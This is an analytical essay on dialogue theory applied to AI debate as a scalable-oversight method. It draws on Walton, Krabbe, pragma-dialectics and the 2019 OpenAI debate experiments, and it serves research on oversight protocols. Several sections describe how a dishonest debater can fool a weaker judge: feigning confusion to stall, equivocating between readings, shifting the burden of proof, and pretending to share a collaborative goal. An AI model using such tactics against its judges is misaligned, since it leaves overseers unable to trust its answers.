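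Walton replies that the types are normative models, or standards for judging conversations, which real talk need not match exactly. He admits that it is often difficult to decide which model applies. For example, the question "Should colleges ban fraternities?" concerns what to do, which suggests deliberation, but students debating it have no power to ban anything, so they may be trying to persuade one another. He advises looking at the goals of the dialogue and of the people in it.

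Types of dialogue can be identified in real transcripts. In a study cited by Walton, Lamiani and colleagues examined 30 consultations between doctors and patients with haemophilia, a bleeding disorder, and found at least one deliberation dialogue in 80% of them. They also used the model to identify those missing an opening or closing stage. But a medical consultation has a fairly predictable purpose, and neither side is trying to hide what it is doing.

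Krabbe and van Laar are more permissive. They hold that several models may fit one conversation and that the analyst can choose between them. The drawback is that two analysts may reach opposite verdicts on the same shift. Walton and Macagno concede that the dialogue types alone are not enough to determine which shifts are legitimate. An evaluator also needs to know the relationship between the speakers, the rules of the institution and what both sides take for granted.

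A further objection is that a dialogue does not seem to aim at the truth if both debaters only want to win. Krabbe replies that an activity can have a goal that differs from its participants' aims. Two people in a persuasion dialogue each want to convince the other, and their efforts can still resolve the dispute. Competition may even be how they reach the shared goal.

That reply explains how AI debate could be useful even though its participants are rewarded for winning, but it is less convincing as an account of a shared goal. Walton and Macagno say that a conversation succeeds only if both participants agree on its goal, whereas in AI debate the goal belongs to the designers. A debater trained to win has no reason of its own to avoid an abusive question that helps it win, so the rules and the judge have to provide one.

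### Changing the type instead of policing it

Designers could also give the debaters a different goal. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They gave two AI consultants multiple-choice questions from three expert-level benchmarks and kept 620 cases in which the consultants disagreed and exactly one was right. A weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then judged the answer.

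In the debate condition, each consultant defended its original answer for five turns and could not change it. In disagreement resolution, the consultants shared the goal of finding the right answer. On each turn they looked for the crux, the premise, step or smaller question their disagreement depended on. They updated their confidence and either kept their answer or adopted the other's. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns, and the judge read the transcript. In a third condition, double consultancy, the consultants gave the judge their arguments without any exchange between them.

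| Judge's accuracy (%) | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| *For comparison: the better consultant's own first answers* | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of consultants, judge and benchmark. Jiang and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple approximation:

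accuracy ≈ P(both consultants end up right) + P(they still disagree) × q

Here q is the chance that the judge picks the right one of two answers. In debate the consultants can't agree, so the first term is zero and the result depends only on q. A judge with no relevant ability is assumed to have a q of one half, and the debate average of 49.2% is close to that. When the consultants may agree, a weak judge can do better, provided that the consultants' confidence is a good guide to whether they are right.

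In the collaborative condition, the consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Most of its mistakes were therefore answers that both consultants had wrongly endorsed. On average, a judge that knew which consultant was stronger would have done slightly better by always trusting that one. Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different ability using the GPT-4o and Claude pair. Disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges by 6.3 points but did worse than debate with the two stronger groups, by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

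Double consultancy also beat debate, by nearly eight points on average, although its consultants never questioned each other. Much of the improvement may therefore come from removing the adversarial exchange rather than from good questioning. The collaborative condition introduced both a shared goal and permission to change sides, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

It also doesn't address dishonest debaters. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a fundamentally dishonest model would threaten both methods. A dishonest consultant could use the search for a crux to stall, or persuade its partner to adopt a wrong answer that the judge would then accept. Changing the type of dialogue removes a reason for abusive questioning but provides little protection against a participant that only pretends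 to share the new goal.

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) also built a system in which debaters revise their views. It is meant for questions where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. Each agent keeps a written structure of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, gives each item a strength between 0 and 1, and revises the structure after cross-examination. The strength of the agent's thesis is normally the average strength of its claims multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of claims. For example, three claims averaging 0.8 give a thesis strength of 0.6. No claim can be stronger than the weakest item it depends on, so a successful question about one definition can weaken every claim that depends on it.

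Giovannelli and Kent name five sources for this structure: Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments, a formal theory of how arguments attack one another (ASPIC+), a theory of how to revise beliefs with as little change as possible (AGM), Bayesian probability, and Karl Popper's idea that claims should be open to refutation. Walton and Krabbe's dialogue types are not among them. Both approaches involve explicit commitments that a speaker can later retract. But in Walton and Krabbe's typology the burden of proof depends on the type of dialogue, while in Giovannelli and Kent's system each agent has its own theory of knowledge, which affects where it thinks the burden lies. Two agents could therefore disagree about who has to prove what, a problem that Walton hopes to avoid by having the parties agree on the issue and the burden at the start.

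## Clarifying questions that remove ambiguity and those that stall

When Alice says the program crashes on an empty list and Bob asks "Why?", he could mean several things. He may want reasons to believe that it crashes. He may accept that it crashes and want to know how this happens. Or he may be questioning the word "crashes", because the program returns a wrong total and he isn't sure this counts as a crash.

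| What Bob wants | Clearer wording | What Alice should supply | What Bob has accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "What do you mean by 'crashes'?" | A definition | Nothing |
| Explanation | "How does that happen?" | An account of the cause | That the program crashes |
| Reasons | "Why should I accept that?" | Evidence, or a retraction | Nothing |

*Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (Bex and Walton, 2011) gives an example of a question that could be asking for either evidence or an explanation. Allen says that the city of Evanston should ban the demolition of its old warehouses because they are architecturally valuable. Beth asks, "Why are they so valuable?" and he answers that older buildings give the town its distinctive character. His answer is evidence if Beth doubts that the warehouses are valuable, and an explanation if she already agrees that they are. Different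 standards apply in each case. For example, an argument fails if it assumes its own conclusion, but a circular explanation can still help someone understand a feedback loop.

In their system, a party may challenge a statement only if the other side is committed to it and the challenger is not. A party may ask for an explanation of a statement only if both sides accept it. If it is unclear whether someone wants to challenge a statement or have it explained, that person has to say which.

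In AI debate, it would be useful to require a debater who asks "Why?" to say whether he wants an explanation or evidence. Suppose Bob asks "Why?" about a claimed crash. Without this rule, he could object that an explanation proves nothing, then object to a proof because he still doesn't see how the crash happens. Under the rule, if he asks for an explanation, he concedes that the crash happens, and if he asks for evidence, he accepts that evidence is enough, even if it doesn't explain the crash.

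"Why?" can also be about the speaker's purpose. In *Causes and Strategies for Requesting Clarification in Dialogue*, Schlangen sorts clarifying questions by what the listener didn't understand, such as a word, the person a name refers to, the relevance of a remark or the intention behind it. If someone remarks that her mother is a lawyer, "Why are you telling me that?" is a question about her intention.

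### Testing whether an explanation has worked

An argument is meant to remove doubt about a statement, whereas an explanation passes on understanding of something both parties accept. Walton's *A new dialectical theory of explanation* (2004) builds a model of dialogue on this difference. The explainer must know something the listener doesn't and have some idea of where the listener's understanding stops. For instance, a new employee may know how photocopiers work in general and only need to hear how the office's copier prints on both sides. The explanation succeeds if the listener follows every premise and step and now understands what was puzzling before.

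If the gap is too wide, the attempt can fail through no one's fault. Walton therefore thinks listeners need a way to say that they don't understand. He mentions a program by Alison Cawsey that gave users a "what?" button and then tried to infer what had confused them.

Such a button would help a debater stall, because that debater would decide whether an explanation had succeeded and would gain by saying it hadn't. *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015) gives a formal version of Walton's model in which the listener can call any statement in an explanation unclear and ask about it next. The rules forbid circular explanations, requests for an explanation the listener already has, and taking back a declaration of understanding. With a finite stock of explanations, the dialogue must end. But if each statement has k explanations, each made up of k statements, and the explanations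 go D levels deep, the number of moves can grow in proportion to kᴰ, which is 243 for k = 3 and D = 5. The worst case is a listener who asks about everything, receives every explanation and understands none of it. A debater with only three speeches could run out of them before the questions stopped.

Walton's later version of the model adds an examination dialogue before the exchange closes, in which the listener has to demonstrate understanding instead of just reporting it. Alice could ask Bob, "What number does line 4 divide by when the list is empty?" If he says zero, he has understood and she needn't explain line 4 again, but if he says one, she knows what to correct.

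The test is better at catching people who wrongly believe they have understood than people who pretend they haven't, because Bob could give a wrong answer on purpose. But he would then be committed to a false statement that the judge can check, so pretending is riskier for him than clicking on "what?".

### Clarifying a statement and improving an idea

Answering a clarifying question can change what a speaker is claiming. Walton and Krabbe hold that a persuasion dialogue can be worthwhile even if nobody changes sides, because critical questions bring out commitments that the parties had not expressed. *Clarifying our Ideas in Persuasion Dialogue* (Forrai, 2016) objects that making a commitment explicit is not the same as making an idea clearer. A speaker may have left an assumption unsaid only because it seemed obvious. If a partner asks about it and the speaker confirms it, the commitment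 becomes explicit, but the speaker's ideas are no clearer.

One of Walton and Krabbe's examples is George, a socialist so tired of postal strikes that he wants a private company to run the post office. A friend points out that this doesn't fit with socialism. George was already open about his socialism, but he can now make it more precise, for example by rejecting all privatisation or by naming exceptions. For Forrai, clarifying an idea means replacing it with a more specific one that keeps part of the original and fits better with the person's other views. He regards this as a welcome side effect of persuasion dialogue rather than one of its main goals.

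He distinguishes it from an ordinary request for clarification, in which a listener finds a remark too unclear to answer, asks about it, and then knows how to continue the conversation. Usually the speaker only has to reword the remark.

When Alice asks what Bob meant in a debate, she wants the meaning his statement had when he made it. If he answers with a better idea that has just occurred to him, he is making a new claim in the old words. Forrai analyses an online discussion in which this happens openly. One participant suggests that people mind inequalities of beauty less than inequalities of wealth because there is a limit to how beautiful anyone can be. Her opponent replies that being white or male has limits too. She then restricts her claim to traits that are advantageous in themselves, and after another objection she adds advantages that are hard to suppress. Forrai counts this as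 clarification because she keeps the idea of limits throughout. A debate judge could equally call it a retreat, and would need to know that she has dropped her earlier claims.

### The 2019 experiments

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI encountered feigned confusion and shifting meanings when they had people play the honest and dishonest debaters as stand-ins for very capable AI systems. The team wanted a way for non-experts to get good answers from experts. They pointed out that paying a physicist according to how convincing the answers look to a layperson would reward lazy and incorrect work.

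At first the debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many paid online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen no debate, or only a single explanation. But the workers hurried through the task. The debates remained unreliable even when clever, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters spent about an hour on them.

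The researchers then stopped looking for small statistical gains and aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading and deciding. They also wanted dishonest answers to feel fundamentally disadvantaged to everyone involved. With such a demanding target, they could change the rules, run a few debates among themselves and quickly see whether the new version still failed.

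Most of the debate questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding concepts more than calculating. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The debaters could be confident of the answer while an attentive judge was still confused.

In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater often escaped by ignoring a question, and the judge lost track of which questions were still unanswered. The dishonest debater could also claim that a question was too vague, or pretend to misunderstand it. Both sides ended up repeating their most compelling points.

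In one transcript about a floating iceberg, the honest debater notes a point of agreement and then asks whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asks what "the density varying" means and whether the overall density should stay constant. In the same message, they also ask why the honest debater gives one answer for two cases with different densities. Barnes and colleagues explain that the dishonest debater did not want to answer, pretended not to understand in order to gain time, and added the new question to try to take control of the debate.

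The team knew what its own players intended, but a judge reading only the words would not. A request to define "density" looks like ordinary scientific care, and the counter-question looks like a fair challenge.

To stop such evasions, the researchers gave the debates a stricter structure. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters, and then objected to parts of the other's argument. Each could concede an objection or challenge it. The next round dealt with a single challenged objection, and the judge decided the whole debate on the narrow dispute left at the end. This made it harder to change the subject, but 250 characters are rarely enough to define an unfamiliar term precisely.

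### One phrase with two meanings

The dishonest debater can use an ambiguous statement X in a short argument:

1. X.
2. X implies Y.
3. So Y.

X has one reading that is true but does not imply Y, and another that implies Y but is false. If the honest debater disputes step 1, the opponent claims to have meant the true reading. If the debater disputes step 2, the opponent claims to have meant the reading that implies Y. The opponent can defend each step this way, even though the argument fails on either reading. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

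In one physics debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the ice sinks lower and the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water would spill only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, which it does not.

The same trick works with numbers. The dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater gets five by adding the three primes up to 5 to two primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two primes in the range, 5 and 7, but the sum counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, no prime is counted twice, but 7 is the only prime in the range.

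In the paper's example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of the signs <, > and =. The dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the honest debater can attack the claim that there are two such primes. If the answer had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead. One question is enough because there are only two readings.

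"The displacement due to the iceberg" is harder to define. It may or may not include the trapped air. It may refer to the volume below the waterline or to the water displaced by the iceberg's weight, and even "weight" has two meanings, because the surrounding air slightly buoys up the ice. Any of these differences could change whether a statement is true. The judge can't simply rule against whoever speaks ambiguously, because the honest debater has the same 250-character limit and will be ambiguous too. The honest debater can try to explain that the opponent has used a phrase in two ways, but the team found that this did not work reliably.

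Banning clarifying questions to prevent stalling would protect debaters who equivocate. Benotti and Blackburn (2017), in *Modeling the clarification potential of instructions*, call clarification requests "not a necessary evil but an intrinsic mechanism of language". In their view, interpreting an utterance largely means working out what clarifying questions it could raise.

Twenty years before the OpenAI experiments, Krabbe (1999), in *Profiles of Dialogue*, had mapped an argument of the same form. A profile of dialogue is a tree of moves and replies that shows which continuations are legitimate at each point. Peter says that the fine skating weather will last. Olga asks why, and he replies that the weather will be good for sports. She makes a fallacy charge, which accuses him of breaking the rules of argument and not merely of being wrong. This reverses their roles, because she now has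 to justify the charge. Krabbe writes her justification in roughly this form, where T is the ambiguous term, r is Peter's reason and p is his conclusion:

T = T₁ or T = T₂; if T = T₁, then r fails; if T = T₂, then r ⇒ p fails.

If "sports" means all sports, the weather can't be good for all of them. If it means some sports, we can't conclude anything about skating. This becomes the argument from the debates when r is replaced with X and p with Y.

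| Statement X | Conclusion Y | X is true if | X implies Y if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The iceberg's displacement increases | The water spills over | Only the ice counts | The ice and the air both count |
| There are two primes between 5 and 10 | There are five primes up to 10 | 5 counts | 5 doesn't count |
| The weather will be good for sports | The skating weather will last | It means some sports | It means all sports |

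In Krabbe's profile, Peter may defend either reading, offer a third, or retract his reason. He says that he meant winter sports. Krabbe doubts that this will save him, but Olga is still at a disadvantage because she has to present both refutations before Peter chooses a meaning, so he can look for one that avoids them. She would do better to ask Peter what he means before he knows how she will attack.

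### Questions to isolated copies

People can't forget on demand, but a developer can restore an AI model to an earlier state. Barnes and colleagues used this idea to design a form of cross-examination, which works as follows:

1. The honest debater picks something the opponent has written and asks about it in at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that text. The copy knows nothing about later attacks and cannot communicate with other copies.
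3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters. The honest debater may put the question to perhaps ten copies.
4. The honest debater uses the answers to decide what to attack, and may show the judge a chosen question and answer in place of an argument.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it uses none of the judge's time until a debater presents an answer. A copy also gains nothing by asking a question in return, since it has no debate to take over.

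In the iceberg example, the question is whether "displacement" covers only the ice or also the air. If the copies usually say only the ice, the honest debater quotes one of them and argues that the water need not spill. If they usually include the air, the honest debater attacks the claim about the iceberg sinking, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copies disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

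Repeated asking makes a contradiction easier to find. Suppose a debater's copies choose one meaning 80% of the time and the other 20%. The chance that ten independent answers include both meanings is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 0.2¹⁰, or about 89%. But a dishonest debater can also ask ten times and pick which answer to show the judge. If an honest debater's copies slip up in only 2% of answers, the chance of at least one slip in ten is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A judge who sees a single odd answer should want to know how many other answers there were.

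A copy may also refuse to answer, or reject every option it is given. The honest debater can then rephrase the question to address the copy's objection and, if the copy is still evasive, show the judge the exchange. If a debater's copy won't say whether a claim is true, the debater should not be able to rely on that claim later, because the opponent can show the judge the refusal. Barnes and colleagues hoped this would be enough, but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method. Their evidence that cross-examination helped came from several practical examples rather than a measured rate of correct verdicts.

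They also had a theoretical argument for letting a debater question copies of her opponent. Suppose the dispute concerns a computation with 2ⁿ steps, whose full state at any moment is too long for the judge to read. Bob gives short descriptions of the state at the start, the middle and the end. In the first round, Alice can ask for a single bit of the middle state that shows which half contains an error. After another round, all three descriptions are vague, and exponentially many exact states may fit each of them, so no manageable number of questions will locate the error. Alice can solve this problem by questioning copies of Bob from the start of the debate. For each bit at each step, the copies have a most common answer, which Alice can predict because she is a copy of the same model. She follows these answers to one faulty step, where Bob must either defend the fault or contradict his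 copies.

With perfect play, cross-examination raises the range of problems the judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in exponential time. Later protocols with mathematical guarantees also use cross-examination, but it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

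In training, a debater benefits if its copies agree with each other but its opponent, also a copy, can't predict them. Barnes and colleagues compared this to two teams playing rock-paper-scissors, where teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to coordinate. They believed this game has no equilibrium, so training on it might be unstable. They also worried that cross-examination could give a dishonest debater new ways to cause delay or force a draw.

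### Good faith among human debaters

Human debaters can't be copied, so they needed a substitute. In one version, good-faith backtracking, a player who gets an unexpected answer to a cross-examination question can return the debate to the round the question was about. The opponent confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there. If they reach the end without backtracking, each has correctly predicted every answer that mattered, so the effect is the same as if both had committed to their answers in advance.

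A losing player could abuse this rule, which was meant to prevent evasive answers, to stall by repeatedly claiming to be surprised and backtracking forever. Barnes and colleagues accepted the risk because they only needed people to imitate a mechanism that AI systems could carry out without relying on good faith. They also asked the players to share what they knew, so genuine surprises would be rare.

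Another version, which had not been tested, uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room before the debate. If Alice suspects that Bob has adapted his answer to later events, Bob's partner reads only the earlier part of the debate and answers the same question. Alice's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins.

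A reader of the write-up noticed that a team with less than an even chance of winning should always demand this test, since a blind guess is right half the time. Another reader agreed that this was a fatal flaw and suggested yes-or-no questions instead, with Bob losing if he and his partner disagreed. But this reader saw that Alice could then make an honest team lose by asking something so obscure and irrelevant that the two partners would probably answer it differently.

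### When a clarifying question is idle

Forrai remarks that a listener who gets a clarification knows how to go on. The cross-examination examples fit this remark, because the answer decides which claim the honest debater attacks. Together they suggest that a clarifying question is idle if no answer would change the asker's next move. This criterion is an inference and appears in neither source.

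The question about "between 5 and 10" removes ambiguity, because the answer determines whether the next attack is on the count or on the addition. Bob's question about what "divides" means in line 4 is stalling if he plans, whatever Alice replies, to say that line 3 stops the program.

The iceberg transcript is more interesting because the question sounds relevant. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into the same weight of water, so the level stays the same whether or not the overall density is constant, provided that the ice floats. The dishonest debater could have said "yes" whatever the answer about density.

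Even someone with a real doubt can often avoid asking a separate question. Schlangen describes a computer assistant told to send a file to Peter. It can ask, "Do you mean Peter Miller?" or it can say that it is sending the file to Peter Miller and proceed, leaving the user free to correct it. A debater can likewise state an interpretation and answer on that basis. A protocol could require this in the main debate and leave open-ended questions for cross-examination.

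The criterion can show that a question is idle, but it can't show that a question is worth asking, so it misses some dishonest questioners. The critic that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained quibbled about whether a number should be real or complex. A debater like that could prepare a different objection for each reading, and its question would meet the criterion even if neither objection mattered.

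The test also wrongly counts some honest questions as idle. Alice may understand what Bob means by "displacement" but ask him to define it because the judge doesn't. Her next move would be the same after any sensible definition, but the judge would follow it better. A fairer test would count a question as idle only if no answer would change either the asker's next move or the judge's view of the dispute.

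A judge can't observe what a debater would have done after a different answer, but Alice could write down her plan before she sees the reply: "If only the ice counts, I'll attack the inference. If the air counts too, I'll attack the premise." The judge would see the plan, but the copy answering the question would not, so it couldn't choose a third meaning to escape both attacks. This would use up some of Alice's words, and nobody seems to have tried it. In a debate without copies, her plan would warn Bob, just as Olga's two refutations warned Peter, so the judge could only wait to see whether Alice uses the answer.

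## Shifting the burden of proof and asking "why" without end

A debater can dodge the burden of proof by answering "Why?" with "Why not?", asking the doubter to prove the opposite. A questioner can also exploit that burden by challenging every reason as soon as the other side gives it, so that the other side never finishes making its case.

### Critical discussion

The Amsterdam scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as an orderly way for two parties to resolve a dispute. Its ideal model, critical discussion, has four stages. The parties first establish that they disagree. They then settle who will defend what, and which facts they both accept. Next they exchange arguments and criticism, and finally they decide whether the defence has succeeded.

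Van Eemeren and Grootendorst (1988), in *Rules for Argumentation in Dialogues*, list what the parties to a dispute may do. The parties may assert things to state a position, argue for it or record the result. They may also accept or reject what the other side says and define their terms. They may make requests only to challenge the other party to defend a position or to ask for arguments. The list excludes outbursts of feeling because they don't directly help to resolve the dispute.

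In this model, one party convinces the other by getting them to accept the claim publicly. No rule can govern whether the listener is privately persuaded, because that is a mental state. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst also forbid unnecessary and pointless contributions. A third identical "Why?" probably breaks that rule, but someone still has to judge whether it is pointless.

Krabbe quotes two of their later rules that apply directly to challenges. Rule 2 requires a party who puts forward a standpoint to defend it if the other party asks. Rule 3 requires an attack to concern a standpoint that the other party has actually put forward. Doubt alone doesn't count as a standpoint, so Olga can question Peter's forecast of fine skating weather without claiming that the weather will turn bad.

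### "Why not?"

When Peter says the skating weather will last and Olga asks why, he could reply, "Why not?" This breaks Rule 2, because he has made a claim and gives no reason for it. It also breaks Rule 3, because he demands a defence of the opposite claim, which Olga never made. He seems to imply that he must be right if she can't prove him wrong. Krabbe adds that if Peter may answer this way, Olga must be free to ask "Why?" again, and they could continue forever without either giving a reason.

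Peter would do better to say, "Well, maybe not," which ends the dispute, or to give a reason, such as that the almanac predicts it. Olga may then accept his claim or criticise his reason. She can ask "So what?" to question whether an almanac's prediction supports the claim, or "Where?" to question whether the almanac really contains this prediction. Neither question obliges her to prove anything. But if she says that the radio has announced a storm, she has made an assertion and must defend it when asked.

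In a different conversation, "Why not?" can be a fair reply. Suppose that Peter and Olga both take it for granted that the fine weather will last, and they are discussing when to go skating. Peter suggests waiting until tomorrow. Olga asks why, he mentions the weather, and she asks "Why?" again. He can now reasonably ask why she suddenly doubts something they had agreed on. Krabbe writes the two meanings of "Why not?" differently, with r standing for the statement about the weather:

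- Why(not-r)? demands a proof that the weather will turn.
- Why(Why(r)?)? demands the grounds for Olga's challenge.

Only the second is proper here, since Olga has not said that the weather will turn. In the dispute about the computer program, Alice could use the second if Bob accepted that an empty list has length zero and later asked her to prove that it does. Both can be worded "Why not?", so a judge has to know what the parties had already accepted to tell them apart. It is less clear what obligations a doubter has when the parties agreed on nothing beforehand.

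### The regress of reasons

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2002), in *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof*, ask when a burden of proof begins and when a party has discharged it. Rule 2 answers only the first question. Bronner (2013), in *Assertions Only?*, shows what can result. Abe says that it looks like rain tomorrow, and Bea asks why she should think that's true. He says that the weatherman said so, and she asks the same question. She asks it again when he says that he saw the weatherman on television. Each time she challenges something Abe has just asserted, so he always owes her another answer.

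Zalabardo traces this problem to Sextus Empiricus, an ancient Greek sceptic, and describes three possible outcomes: the reasons go on forever, they run in a circle, or they stop at an assumption with no evidence behind it.

Michael Rescorla distinguished two positions on when a speaker must defend an assertion. Dialectical foundationalists hold that, for some assertions, a challenge alone does not oblige the speaker to give a defence. Dialectical egalitarians hold that a speaker must defend or withdraw any assertion that someone challenges. *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* (Rescorla, 2009) defends a broadly egalitarian view. Rescorla counts Aristotle and Wittgenstein among the foundationalists, and van Eemeren, Grootendorst and the ancient sceptics among the egalitarians.

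Rhode (2017), in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, defines a claim P as standing by default if its speaker has to support or retract it only once the challenger has given support for not-P. Rhode takes eight kinds of candidate from Rescorla, including reports of feelings ("I feel happy"), of what the speaker perceives ("I see a ship") and of the speaker's own past ("I have never been to Tasmania"), as well as simple arithmetic (1 − 1 = 0).

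The simplest argument for foundationalism is that it seems absurd to demand a proof that 1 − 1 = 0. Rhode replies that this assumes the demand is improper, which the egalitarian denies. An egalitarian would just answer it, perhaps by saying that one, less one, is none. Protecting claims because they seem obvious is also dangerous. Another of the eight kinds of protected claim is whatever a particular community counts as basic knowledge, and Rhode's example is "The Earth is flat."

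Foundationalists can also point out that some decisions can't wait. A criminal court has to reach a verdict on incomplete evidence, so it presumes innocence until the prosecution proves guilt. Rhode rejects the comparison for philosophy, where nothing urgent depends on the answer. But an AI debate is more like a trial in this respect, because the judge has to decide after a few rounds.

The third argument is that if every claim needs support, a regress follows and it seems that nobody can ever establish anything. Egalitarians reply that the duty to support a claim arises only when someone challenges it, and that few people keep challenging forever. Failing to convince such a person also doesn't oblige a speaker to give up a belief. Rescorla, whom Rhode quotes, thinks the regress shows only that "there is simply no reasoning with some people". In *Epistemic and Dialectical Regress*, Rescorla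 combines the two positions by holding that beliefs can rest on foundations although no assertion in a dialogue is exempt from challenge.

That reply is reasonable for people, who can walk away from a tireless questioner, but an AI debater can't leave. Its opponent may also gain from never accepting an answer.

Rhode's own case for egalitarianism depends on the purpose of the dialogue. In a sample of 110 journal articles in analytic philosophy, 95% were persuasion dialogues. Rhode argues that someone who wants to persuade an opponent has to defend whatever the opponent questions, but doesn't extend this beyond analytic philosophy. In AI debate, the debaters are trying to persuade the judge. By the same reasoning, Alice would have to answer doubts that the judge shares, but not every doubt that Bob expresses.

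Peter Klein, an infinitist, accepts the endless chain of reasons. He thinks a belief would need infinitely many reasons to be justified as fully as possible, but that knowledge requires less. Inusah (2020), in *The Regress Challenge, Infinitism and Rational Dialectics*, argues that infinitism is also the best answer to the regress in dialogue. Turri, in *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*, argues that a foundationalist can make a doubted claim more credible just as well as an infinitist can. A debater with three short speeches has time to give only a few reasons.

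### Showing instead of asserting

Bronner questions the assumption, usually shared by both sides, that only another assertion can justify an assertion. If he says his pocket watch is broken and someone asks why they should believe it, he can show them its smashed face. The questioner can't then ask, "Why think that's true?", because a watch is neither true nor false. In a story from Rescorla, a man tells the pianist Edward Steuermann that nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann says he does, and the man calls him a liar. Bronner points out that Steuermann could settle the matter by playing some from memory.

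Some AI debates can end similarly. In the prime-counting example, Bob's challenges lead to a single number that the judge can test. In the program dispute, the judge could run the code on an empty list.

Bronner admits that showing works only for claims the senses can help settle, and that the questioner can still ask, "Why think that's relevant?" This is the same challenge as Olga's "So what?" Bob could watch the program crash and ask why one crash on one computer matters. Any answer is a new assertion, and he can challenge its relevance too.

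### Dialogue games and their records

Since about 1970, logicians and computer scientists have written rules for arguments as if they were board games. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, reviews these games and credits Charles Hamblin with starting the modern study of them. Each player has a commitment store, a public record of what that player has accepted. In most of these games the basic moves affect it as follows:

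| Move | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|
| Claim or concede a statement | Adds the statement |
| Give an argument | Adds at least its premises |
| Retract a statement | Removes the statement |
| Ask "Why?" | None |

A player who only asks "Why?" therefore keeps an empty store, with nothing in it for the opponent to attack.

Jim Mackenzie's 1979 game has unusual rules that reduce this advantage. When Alice makes a claim, it enters both players' stores, and Bob has to challenge it to remove it from his. The game also records challenges, which prevents circular arguments. If Bob asks why p is true and Alice offers q, she can't offer p when he asks why q is true.

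Mackenzie also has a rule against pretended doubt. If Bob challenges something that his commitments imply in one step of reasoning, Alice can demand that he either accept it or give up one of those commitments. Someone committed to p, "if p then q" and "if q then r" therefore has to accept q on demand, but can still ask for a proof of r, which takes two steps.

In Walton and Krabbe's 1995 game, each player must respond to everything in the opponent's last turn. A player has to concede or challenge every premise of an argument and the unstated step from the premises to the conclusion. An argument with two premises therefore offers three things to challenge. If White keeps defending each one with another two-premise argument, Black can issue nine challenges in the next turn and 27 in the one after that. The game ends after a fixed number of turns, and nobody wins unless someone gives in, so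 Black can secure at least a draw by conceding nothing.

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) describes a game that always has a current winner. Every reply either attacks or surrenders to one of the opponent's earlier moves. The opening claim, like any attacking move, is "in" if the opponent has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out". Otherwise it is out. The claim's defender is winning while it is in. For example, Alice's claim starts in, an unanswered "Why?" from Bob puts it out, and a reason from Alice brings it back in.

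In the stricter version of the game, every attack has to be relevant, meaning it changes whether the opening claim is in or out. A player can concede a point only where attacking it would have been relevant. The player who is losing keeps the turn until the claim's standing changes.

### Eight moves under the rules

The exchange below applies this stricter version and Prakken's optional commitment rules to the dispute over the program. An illegal move doesn't count, and the same player tries again.

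| | Move | Legal? | Reason | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice: "The program crashes on an empty list." | Yes | A dispute can open with a claim | In |
| 2 | Bob: "Why should I accept that?" | Yes | He challenges an assertion | Out |
| 3 | Alice: "Why not?" | No | Bob has asserted nothing, and a challenge can't answer a challenge | Out |
| 4 | Alice: "Line 4 divides by the length of the list, and the length is zero." | Yes | She gives reasons for the challenged claim | In |
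| 5 | Bob: "I agree that the length is zero." | Yes | He concedes a premise he could have attacked | In |
| 6 | Bob: "Why should I accept that the length is zero?" | No | He has just conceded it | In |
| 7 | Bob: "Why should I accept that the program crashes?" | No | He gave the same reply to the same claim in move 2 | In |
| 8 | Bob: "Why should I accept that line 4 divides by the length?" | Yes | He challenges a premise for the first time | Out |

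The rules stop Alice from shifting the burden of proof in move 3 and Bob from retracting a concession in move 6. A separate ban on giving the same reply to the same move twice blocks move 7. The relevance rule alone would not have blocked it, because a new unanswered challenge to the opening claim would make that claim "out" again. If the debate were in ordinary language, Bob could reword the challenge, and the judge would have to notice that it was the same one.

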